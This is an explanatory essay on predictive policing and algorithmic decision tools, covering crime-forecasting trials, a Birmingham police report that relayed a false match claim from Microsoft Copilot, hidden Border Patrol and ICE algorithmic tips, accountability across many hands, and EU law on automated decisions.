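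Their model came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock raises the chance of further shocks nearby. It calculates the expected rate of crime in a box at time *t* as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the box's usual crime rate, which the model estimates from a year of records. The sum adds an amount for each earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. A box can therefore rank highly because it usually has a lot of crime or because a crime happened there last night.

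The analysts could use any method they liked. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on where known repeat offenders lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours and gave most weight to small clusters of recent crimes. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy on forecasts that patrols had not received, because a patrol might prevent a predicted crime and make a correct forecast look wrong.

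| Area | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The share of crimes that fell inside the model's boxes was 1.4 to 2.2 times the share that fell inside the analysts' boxes. Each set missed more than nine crimes in ten, but the boxes covered only about 1% of Southwest and about 0.1% of each of the two Kent areas. The analysts did about as well as a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes. Depending on the area, 8% to 19% of the analysts' boxes had no crime in them during the whole experiment.

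The trial's evidence on preventing crime is weaker than its evidence on predicting it. In three Los Angeles divisions, the trial randomly assigned patrols each day to the model's boxes or the analyst's, and officers did not know which they had. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols following the model reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols following the analysts had no statistically significant effect. But the 7.4% is based on the correlation between crime and the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and those minutes were not randomly assigned. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with more crime. This could produce the same correlation even if the patrols prevented no crime. The two estimates are also so uncertain that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

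Five of the seven researchers had a financial interest in the result because they held stock in PredPol, the company whose program inspired CAS. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham had also co-founded the company. The two without stock worked for the police forces in the trial. The researchers disclosed these ties, and comparing both sets of boxes with recorded crimes leaves less room for bias than a customer satisfaction survey would. Even so, an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figures.

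The result is still evidence against the Dutch officers' choice of places. They ignored areas without a burglary in the past week and relied on a tool that summarised past crimes, which resembles the approach that did worst in the trial. The withheld alerts in Baden-Württemberg are further evidence, because the software did better than the operators there too. If CAS was nearly as good as these programs, substitution probably made the choice of locations less accurate.

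That assumption is doubtful, because the police had not established how useful CAS was by the time they began to phase it out. The analysts in the trial also had a narrower job than the intelligence officers, since they only had to mark boxes and did not explain a problem or suggest anything other than a patrol. Because the Dutch managers had ignored the full list of forecasts, the list could have been more accurate than the officers' advice and still have prevented less crime.

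The officers might have done best to leave the ranking of locations to the model and use their own knowledge to rule out obvious mistakes, decide what kind of response each place needed, and tell managers what the model did not cover. The evidence that people predict less accurately than a model does not show that they are worse at these other tasks. For this to work, the managers would have needed to know which part of the advice came from CAS.

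### An AI tool's claim in a police report

False information from an AI tool was treated as police intelligence in Birmingham in 2025, the reverse of the Dutch case, in which people's judgement was mistaken for a model's output. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. On 16 October, the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on the conditions for holding sports events, decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend, as West Midlands Police had recommended.

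The police had first planned for the supporters to come. They changed their minds mainly because of what they believed had happened during the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Two inquiries later examined the evidence. The first was by Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. His letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), gave preliminary findings and listed eight inaccuracies in a police report to the advisory group. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee then published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February.

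The order of events matters, because it limits what the AI tool can have caused.

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the advisory group | What the inquiries found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing | Largely accurate on Amsterdam |
| 10 October | A letter justifying the exclusion of away supporters | False or exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | Another spoken briefing, after which the group decided on the ban | Did not repeat the errors in the letter |
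| 24 October | A written report, for a fresh look at the decision | Repeated those errors and added a football match that never took place |

The report's clearest error was its claim that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. A member of the force told the inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Police staff used the claim as part of the case for a ban, which Copilot itself had not recommended.

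It would be wrong to say that an AI error got the supporters banned. The match cannot have led to the original decision, because it first appeared in a report eight days later. Other material from Copilot may have contributed. The Home Affairs Committee found that some claims in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, and Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. But the police already favoured excluding the supporters by 8 October, when the commander in charge asked the group to review their attendance. The chair then asked for a clearer justification, which the letter provided.

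People also made mistakes without using Copilot. The report said that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Nobody can reconstruct exactly what the two forces said to each other, because the West Midlands officer threw away his handwritten notes after typing them up as an email.

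Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the police's assessment, and the committee agreed. The errors he lists fit this conclusion, since they made the Maccabi supporters seem more dangerous or the disorder in Amsterdam more serious. Some of the material in the report had also bypassed the people in the force's intelligence structure whose job was to test such claims, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation took no part in writing the report.

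Information about the claim's origin was then lost as the claim moved up the hierarchy, much as information about the use of CAS was in the Dutch department. On 1 December, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to correct this. The committee found that staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first, although others in the force knew by the second hearing. It accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

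Guildford retired in January 2026, and the police complaints body, the IOPC, opened an investigation. In August, it said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It also says that the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, but the ban dates from 16 October, so the report can have underpinned only the group's second look at the decision.

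In one respect, the Birmingham report was easier to check than the advice at the Dutch station. It named two teams and a date, so anyone could have looked up the match, and its account of Amsterdam began to lose credibility when *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it. The Dutch slides gave managers instructions but no figures or sources. A manager who doubted the advice would have had to ask the intelligence officers where it came from, and Waardenburg describes no manager who did.

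## Passing the instruction to the people who carry it out

Patrol officers usually know only what someone tells them about a recommendation in the handover, the spoken or written message that passes the task to them. In their slides, the Dutch intelligence officers told managers what to do but not where the advice came from, and a patrol officer further along the chain may learn even less.

### What a handover should contain

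The recipient needs to know six things: what to do, why, how reliable the information is, where it came from, when the instruction expires and how to report back. Suppose burglary software marks the area around an imaginary Mill Road. A patrol might receive a map with a circle on it and a request for extra attention. A complete handover could look like this:

> Between 4 and 8 p.m. today and tomorrow, walk the alley behind Mill Road for 15 minutes and tell residents about any unlocked gates. Burglars came in that way on Sunday and Monday. The software puts the chance of another burglary at about 1 in 20 each evening, up from 1 in 100. The forecast is the software's, and the point about gates is mine. Stop after tomorrow, or sooner if you hear of an arrest. Text me whether you went and what you saw. (Duty analyst)

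This takes about half a minute to read.

| Part | What the officer can do with it | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Do what the analyst had in mind | Officers invent their own responses, such as stopping people when the analyst wanted residents warned |
| Reason | Notice when it no longer applies | A patrol drives past the front doors while the burglars use the back |
| Reliability | Weigh the task against an emergency call | A small chance looks like a certainty, or a few quiet evenings discredit the forecast |
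| Source | Ask a question or check the claim | An error survives because nobody knows whom to ask, as with the football match in the West Midlands report |
| Expiry | Stop at the right time | Patrols keep coming after the police have caught the burglar |
| How to report back | Tell the analyst what happened | The analyst can't tell a bad forecast from a patrol that never went |

Officers who know the odds can also judge the forecast more fairly. If the chance of a burglary is 1 in 20 each evening, there is about a 60% chance that a patrol will cover ten evenings without one happening (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). An officer who hasn't been told the odds may decide after the third quiet evening that the software is useless. Knowing the odds also helps officers set priorities, since they may reasonably decide that the alley can wait until after an emergency call.

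### Predictions without an agreed response in Chicago and Shreveport

Two early evaluations of predictive policing in the United States show what can happen when nobody decides what action should follow a prediction. In 2013, the Chicago police tried out a list of 426 people whom a model had estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence. The department sent the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action, but gave them little guidance on what to do.

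*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it. It also compared the city's homicides with the earlier trend, and drew on interviews with police leaders and observation of meetings about crime figures. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The programme had no detectable effect on homicides in the city. The paper suggests that some officers may have used the names as leads for solving cases.

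If so, police were using a list meant for prevention as a list of suspects. "At risk of gun violence" could mean that a person might shoot someone or might be shot, and an officer without instructions could choose either reading. However, matching is imperfect, and people on the list may have been more involved in shootings in ways the police records did not show. We also can't tell from the study whether a well-defined intervention would have saved lives, because commanders had no common intervention to test.

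The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested forecasts of property crime for seven months in 2012. Three police districts received maps of small squares with a high predicted risk, and three others used conventional maps of recent crimes. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups.

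The districts with forecasts were supposed to meet monthly to agree on a strategy. These meetings did not take place, and the districts' actions and effort differed widely and changed over time. The result therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, because the uneven response could equally explain it. With only six districts, the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect anyway.

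### How Philadelphia officers used their squares

The Philadelphia police gave officers a more definite task in their 2015–2016 experiment. In some districts, a marked or unmarked car had to patrol three 500-foot squares that the HunchLab software selected for each shift. Eight researchers rode along for just over 100 eight-hour shifts and took notes on what officers did and said. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) report their observations in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*.

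Some officers accepted the assignment and found a use for it. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised to find streets she had never patrolled. Others liked having time to talk to residents, who sometimes told them about recent crimes.

The squares determined where officers went but left open much of what they did there. During a December evening shift meant to prevent violent crime, two officers found a woman asking for money outside a shop. They recorded her identity card details for a stop form and told her to move along. Later, in a quiet square that made no sense to them, they told a group of children, one perhaps ten years old, to go indoors because of the curfew. The researcher thought some people might see this as harassment, but also noted that the children were playing in the middle of a dark street. None of these people had anything to do with the shootings and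 robberies the software was meant to predict. They met the police because the officers had to be there and had little else to do.

Officers who resented the assignment often had a practical reason. The cars came out of the district's normal supply, and a supervisor complained that the extra cars and overtime promised by a senior officer had not arrived. One officer pointed to the ten jobs still waiting and asked, in effect, whether anyone seriously expected him to patrol a square. Officers in the assigned cars did not have to answer calls from elsewhere, and some became angry listening to calls they believed they could not attend. They were allowed to help colleagues who asked for backup, but many did not understand this early in the experiment. A sentence explaining it in the handover might have removed that worry.

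Their other complaints concerned timing. One officer said an area had been one of the squares, was no longer one two days later, and then had a homicide. Two others believed they had received roughly the same squares three nights in a row, with no violence in them, while a homicide had occurred about a block outside one. They expected the software to send them to that spot afterwards, since one shooting can lead to another in revenge, but it did not.

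A short explanation could have helped. The chance of a violent crime in one small square on one shift was tiny, so three quiet nights were very little evidence about the forecast's accuracy. The developer had also added a small random element so that the same squares would not come up every day, so an officer who saw a square disappear could not tell whether the risk had fallen or the square had been dropped at random. The complaint about the homicide is harder to dismiss, because the officers knew something relevant and could not add it.

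The same officers were generally happy with the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest this may be because a crime map shows what has happened and leaves officers to draw their own conclusions. Some officers wanted to adjust the squares themselves. That would make the instruction easier to accept but might make the patrols less accurate, since the analysts in Los Angeles and Kent chose worse places than a model did. A force could let officers propose an extra location and record it separately, which would show over time whose choices were better.

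The notes do not show how many officers held each view, and some may have spoken differently because a researcher was in the car. Philadelphia's police department had also taken part in several earlier experiments and tolerated this one without much enthusiasm. A force that had chosen the software itself might have met less resistance.

### Points for following directions

For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 people in four British police forces in 2017 and 2019. One, a chief inspector helping to develop predictive software, wanted it to send tasks to officers' phones. An app would direct an officer to a hotspot and might specify a 20-minute foot patrol, much as Uber's app sends a driver to a passenger.

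The chief inspector expected officers to resist, so he and a software developer proposed turning the work into a game. An officer would earn a point for reaching the hotspot and another for completing the task, and the force could publish the scores. He wanted more control because, he said, officers like driving towards the city centre on the faster roads and so miss the hotspots on side streets.

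Some officers said they would switch the software on but rarely follow its directions, and others said they would switch it off. A force that tracked how many officers used the app would count the first group as successes. Awarding points for arrival has a similar weakness, because an officer can earn one just by driving through.

Many sceptics objected that the predictions told them what they already knew. A detective inspector who tried a tool for domestic violence found that it recommended the people and places she would have chosen herself. The tool could still help an officer who is new to the area and may not know what she knows, which suggests that experienced officers need a different handover from new ones.

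The other objection was bias in the data. One officer said that "if you go to hotspots… hotspots get hotter", because officers who visit a place more often also record more there, and those records affect the next forecast. This complicates reporting back, because the analyst needs to know what the patrol found, but if the record doesn't show that the patrol was sent because of a forecast, the model may treat the additional records as a rise in crime.

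The interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour, because many of the 40 people were describing what they intended to do, and the group included analysts, developers and officers responsible for strategy as well as frontline police. The researchers in Philadelphia had some direct evidence of behaviour because they could see where the car went.

### Traffic stops that conceal a federal tip

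The people who wrote those handovers had little reason to hide where the predictions came from, but the US Border Patrol has deliberately concealed the source of its tips. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation of the programme, draws on court and police records and on interviews with people including eight former officials who spoke anonymously.

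Cameras, many of them hidden in roadside barrels, photograph number plates near both land borders and far into the interior. An algorithm flags unusual patterns in vehicles' origins, destinations and routes for a person to inspect. Border Patrol agents may then ask local police to stop the vehicle. The local officer finds a traffic offence, such as speeding or failing to signal, and gives that as the reason for the stop. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops.

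In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop and said his pickup and trailer could contain contraband. Gutierrez Lugo was carrying parcels to Mexico for a small transport company. He agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer explained that the company's customers usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to seize the money and the vehicle, after the employer spent an estimated $20,000 on lawyers.

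The police had been told what to do and given a reason of sorts. They also knew about the route, because they questioned Gutierrez Lugo about it. They apparently didn't know how often such a route leads to contraband. An officer who knew that most such tips come to nothing might have seen the failure to find anything in the trailer as the expected result, and would have had less reason to find the cash suspicious than one who thought the tip was strong.

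Alek Schott's case shows how little the written record may contain. In 2022, Border Patrol asked sheriff's deputies near San Antonio to stop Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town closer to the border, stayed the night and had a business meeting with a colleague. The deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Schott sued. One of the deputies, Joel Babb, testified that in reports of whisper stops he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge", a phrase that acknowledges a tip but reveals little about it. Babb had been in a WhatsApp group with federal agents and had deleted the chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages.

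Tau and Burke do not establish whether the algorithm or an agent first picked out either man, and the local police may not have known. Babb said only that federal agents watch travel patterns and "have a lot of toys over there".

It is also unclear how well the tips work. A former agent in California said that 85% of the program's stops led to contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful case based on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These statements come from different places and may describe different kinds of stop, so they may not contradict each other. If agents recorded the result of every tip, including stops where they found nothing, the agency would not have to rely on memory.

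Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that this use is governed by "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the Constitution. It declined to describe specific uses, citing national security.

### Tips based on financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that, besides using travel patterns, Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Border Patrol calls the units Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. They are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which also oversees CBP.

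The officer who stopped a driver named Olson could cite an obstructed number plate. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, which summarises the investigation, notes that the financial analysis behind the stop stayed hidden. 404 Media identified teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican border. CBP declined to say whether there are others.

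Financial patterns may be even harder for a roadside officer to assess than a route. An officer can ask a driver about a short trip to the border and form some view of the answer. Someone who makes unusual cash withdrawals might be hiding income, paying a builder or leaving a violent partner. An officer who knows only that the car "may be worth searching" doesn't know to ask about the withdrawals.

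### The officer who did not know what was behind the lead

Officers can also receive unexplained leads from their own agency. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, uses ELITE, a tool developed by the software company Palantir. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* (2026), the tool shows potential deportation targets on a map, provides a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address.

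In December 2025, an ICE deportation officer told a federal court in Oregon that a raid had followed an ELITE lead. The officer compared the tool to Google Maps and said it showed how many people lived in an area and how likely they were to be there. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports from the testimony that the officer did not know what data or evidence had produced the recommendations.

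The case concerns a woman, identified in court as M-J-M-A-, whom ICE arrested in Woodburn on 30 October 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's finding that ELITE marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities and could include people who had since become citizens. The judge highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate".

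The agents had gone to an apartment complex based on intelligence from the Portland field office. In a group chat, one officer called it "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. The agents checked number plates at random. They then followed a white van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving.

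During the arrest, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for a match with Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The first search returned a similar person, but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned someone else. The agents had leads about a building and a vehicle, as well as a resemblance, but none of these established who she was.

Laperruque argues that ELITE's rating drove ICE's actions. That seems right about the choice of location, but the decision to follow the van came from a plate check. Another agent testified to verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, and that pressure may also have mattered.

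Officers could also easily misread the score, which estimates whether an address is current. Before arresting someone without a warrant, an immigration officer must have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. An address score of 95 out of 100 would be no evidence of either, but an officer who doesn't know what data produced a lead may not realise this.

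ICE has reportedly given some of its tools more authority than the testimony supports. Congressman Bennie Thompson said that ICE officials had described an apparent Mobile Fortify match as "definitive", even when a birth certificate contradicts it. In the Woodburn case, the officer with the phone could not tell whether the app had found the right woman.

In February 2026, Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also document the circumstances of such arrests and report on them every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order does not prohibit ELITE.

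The government replied that ICE's acting director had already solved the problem in a January memo, which told agents to make and document this assessment for every warrantless arrest. The judge was not convinced that agents were following the memo. The government appealed in April. On 2 November, according to Habeas Dockets' docket for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, Kasubhai ruled that the defendants had "consistently failed to follow" his order.

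### What a hidden source prevents

Someone who receives an unexplained tip can act on it or ignore it, but can hardly check it. If Babb had known that the suspicion rested on a single overnight trip, he could have asked Schott about the business meeting, telephoned the colleague and let Schott go. Without knowing the source, he also could not tell whether a second tip independently confirmed the first or came from the same plate reader.

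A court reviewing a traffic stop may not learn that an algorithm prompted it. Since *Whren v. United States* (1996), US courts have generally accepted a real traffic offence, such as speeding, as grounds for a stop, whatever the officer's motive. A judge who hears only about the speeding will examine only the speeding. But under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police cannot keep a driver longer than the traffic offence requires unless they have reason to suspect a crime. If that suspicion came from an algorithm, the judge needs to know what the algorithm flagged and how often it is right.

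Parallel construction is the practice of presenting a different origin for evidence to protect the real one. It can also conceal information that would help a defendant, for example that a facial recognition search returned several other plausible faces. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training slide: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

The person stopped has the best information for correcting a mistake but doesn't know what to correct. Gutierrez Lugo's employer could explain the cash because the police had found it. A driver whose bank records prompted the stop would have no reason to mention them while answering questions about a dirty number plate. By contrast, Laperruque describes an officer telling a woman on a long road trip in September 2025 that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious, which gave her a chance to dispute it.

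The concealment can continue after the stop. ICE also uses scoring tools when deciding whether to release someone from detention. Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* reports that the department's inventory indicates that neither the detainee nor their lawyer will be told the result.

Agencies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. When CBP resisted the release of records in Texas, it argued that disclosure would help people avoid detection and endanger officers. A smuggler who knows where every camera is can drive around them. That is a reason to hide the cameras' locations from the public, but not to hide the tip's existence from the judge or its reliability from the deputy.

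The Oregon court has shown one way to treat withheld documents separately from missing data. When the government withheld documents under a claimed law enforcement privilege, Kasubhai ruled in September 2026 that the privilege did not apply and that the government had in any case waived it. He added that an existing protective order, which limits who may see confidential material, addressed the concerns about disclosure. He gave the government seven days to produce the documents without redactions, and he also allowed further questioning about missing data from one of the agents.

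A Border Patrol agent could give a deputy most of the missing information without revealing a camera. The agent might say that the vehicle made a short overnight trip to the border, that a plate-reading system flagged it, that nobody has linked the driver to a crime, and what share of similar stops have turned up contraband. The message would also include the name of an agent to call and a requirement to reply even if the search finds nothing. The deputy might then decide that the trip does not justify an hour at the roadside.

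## Who answers for the decision

When a deputy stops a driver because of a hidden tip, the driver may find nobody who can answer for the stop. The deputy acted on an agent's message, the agent may have relied on an algorithm, and the algorithm's designers have never heard of the driver. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because it combines four questions that can have different answers: who caused the outcome, who had the authority to decide, who must explain the decision, and who bears the consequences.

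### A suspended benefit payment

Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model to find people who claim benefits at an address where they no longer live. The model's builder included low water use as a warning sign. One claimant spends five weeks in hospital, so her water use drops and her score rises to 91 out of 100. An intermediary, who has six minutes for each case, sees the score and writes to the manager that the claimant "appears to have moved out". The claimant's file contains a letter about the hospital stay, but the intermediary does not open it. The manager orders a home visit and tells the officer to suspend the payment if nobody answers. Nobody does, and the claimant comes home to find her rent unpaid. When a newspaper reports the case, the office blames human error and reprimands the intermediary.

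| Person | Part in causing it | Authority | What the person can explain | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Made low water use a warning sign | To choose the model's variables | How the score works, but nothing about the claimant | None |
| Intermediary | Turned a score into a statement about the claimant | To advise the manager | Why the case went forward, but not why the score was high | A reprimand |
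| Manager | Ordered suspension if nobody answered | To suspend payments | Only what the intermediary wrote | None |
| Officer | Treated an unanswered door as enough | To carry out the instruction | What happened at the door | An angry telephone call |

All four helped cause the suspension, since any of them could have prevented it, but only the manager had the authority to order it. The claimant suffers by far the worst consequences, and nobody she speaks to can give her a full explanation. The officer refers her to the manager, who has only one sentence from the intermediary, and the intermediary has only one number from the model.

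Legally, the office itself would usually have to answer for the decision. European data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and requires it to be able to show that it complied. The claimant therefore has an organisation to complain about, but this doesn't determine which official should have opened the file.

### Many hands

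In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, which is unfair if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets everyone in it escape blame. He preferred to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

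These excuses often depend on what colleagues did. The intermediary did not know about the hospital stay, which is a poor excuse if they had time to read the file. If the manager's six-minute limit left them too little time, the excuse is better and part of the blame moves to the manager. The builder might say that a person was supposed to check every score, much as the Dutch data professionals expected colleagues to catch their mistakes.

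*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes a case in which each organisation could say another was responsible. In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A facial recognition program had selected her from billions of photographs. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, although she could prove she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

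The program's manufacturer said that its product was one tool in a broader investigation and that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools. Both statements may be accurate, but neither identifies who should have checked where Lipps was. Vagle notes that it is unclear how much corroboration took place before the warrant for her extradition. Without that information, no one can fairly divide the blame between the investigators, their partner agency and whoever approved the warrant.

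### The moral crumple zone

Blame can fall on one person, as it did on the intermediary in the welfare case. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the system takes the blame despite having only limited control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind the system.

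One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators believed it was closed and made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, although the design of the panel had made their mistake likely.

Whether the welfare intermediary is in a crumple zone depends on how much control the job gave them. If reading a file takes ten minutes and the manager expects ten cases an hour, nobody in that job could have read every file. An intermediary who had an hour for each case and still didn't read the file would have been careless. Elish's idea explains why blame can be unfair, but it doesn't excuse an official who had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

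The prospect of blame can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong, as it did when PRECOBS operators accepted doubtful alerts to protect themselves. A manager who wants honest screening therefore has to protect people who reject an alert for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

Organisations sometimes assign too little responsibility for a decision to the intermediary. At the Dutch police station, managers credited CAS with a fall in burglaries, although the intelligence officers had discarded most of its forecasts and had a great deal of control over the advice. If the officers' choices had sent patrols to the wrong places, managers would probably have blamed the model.

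### Does human oversight legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that called for some form of human oversight, compared them with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then legitimise faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can reassure the public that a person checks every result. They also make it easier to shift responsibility from the agency and the supplier to frontline staff.

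Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

The evidence on whether people can catch errors is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The Joint Research Centre's overseers failed to prevent discrimination, but Allegheny County's screeners corrected many wrong scores. Still, his point about legitimacy doesn't depend on every reviewer failing, because an agency can cite a reviewer in defence of its tool without having checked what the reviewer achieves.

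The best reply to Green starts with the claimant's need for an official who can read the hospital letter and restart her payment that afternoon. Public approval of the model would not help her, because a model can deserve approval and still be wrong about her. A court or an ombudsman can also question a named reviewer about what they read and why they found it convincing.

A named reviewer protects the claimant only if the reviewer has access to the file, enough time and the power to reverse the decision. Otherwise, giving the claimant a name would just direct her anger at someone who could not change the outcome. Even an excellent reviewer does not justify using a bad model. If the model often wrongly flags hospital patients as fraudsters, the office still has a bad model and a long queue of corrections. It seems best to keep both safeguards, with public scrutiny to decide whether the office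 may use the model and a named reviewer to deal with the individual case.

### European law on automated decisions

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of personal data outside criminal law enforcement, including those of welfare offices. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A welfare office would normally need an authorising law to make such a decision.

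The word "solely" gives agencies a reason to put a person between the model and the decision. To prevent a sham, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The suspended payment is a borderline case under this standard. Three people handled it after the model had scored the claimant, and the manager could have stopped it. But apart from the closed door that the officer saw, none of them looked at anything that might have contradicted the score.

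A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police use of personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because few people could freely refuse a police request. The directive also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

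Both laws protect a person who is the subject of a decision, so they apply much more clearly to a face match or a risk score than to a crime map. A forecast that sends a patrol to a street is not obviously a decision about anyone who lives there, even if the patrol then questions them. So when an intermediary sends out burglary alerts, the rules on automated decisions may barely apply to the forecast itself.

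The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. A draft compromise among member states, which was a negotiating text and not law, appeared to drop the change to the article's basic structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### When the score is the decision

The biggest gap in Article 22 was that the organisation that calculates a score could say somebody else made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights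 as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that a "decision", the first of Article 22's three conditions, is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. The second condition, automated processing, was met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. For the third, a significant effect, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision where the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit.

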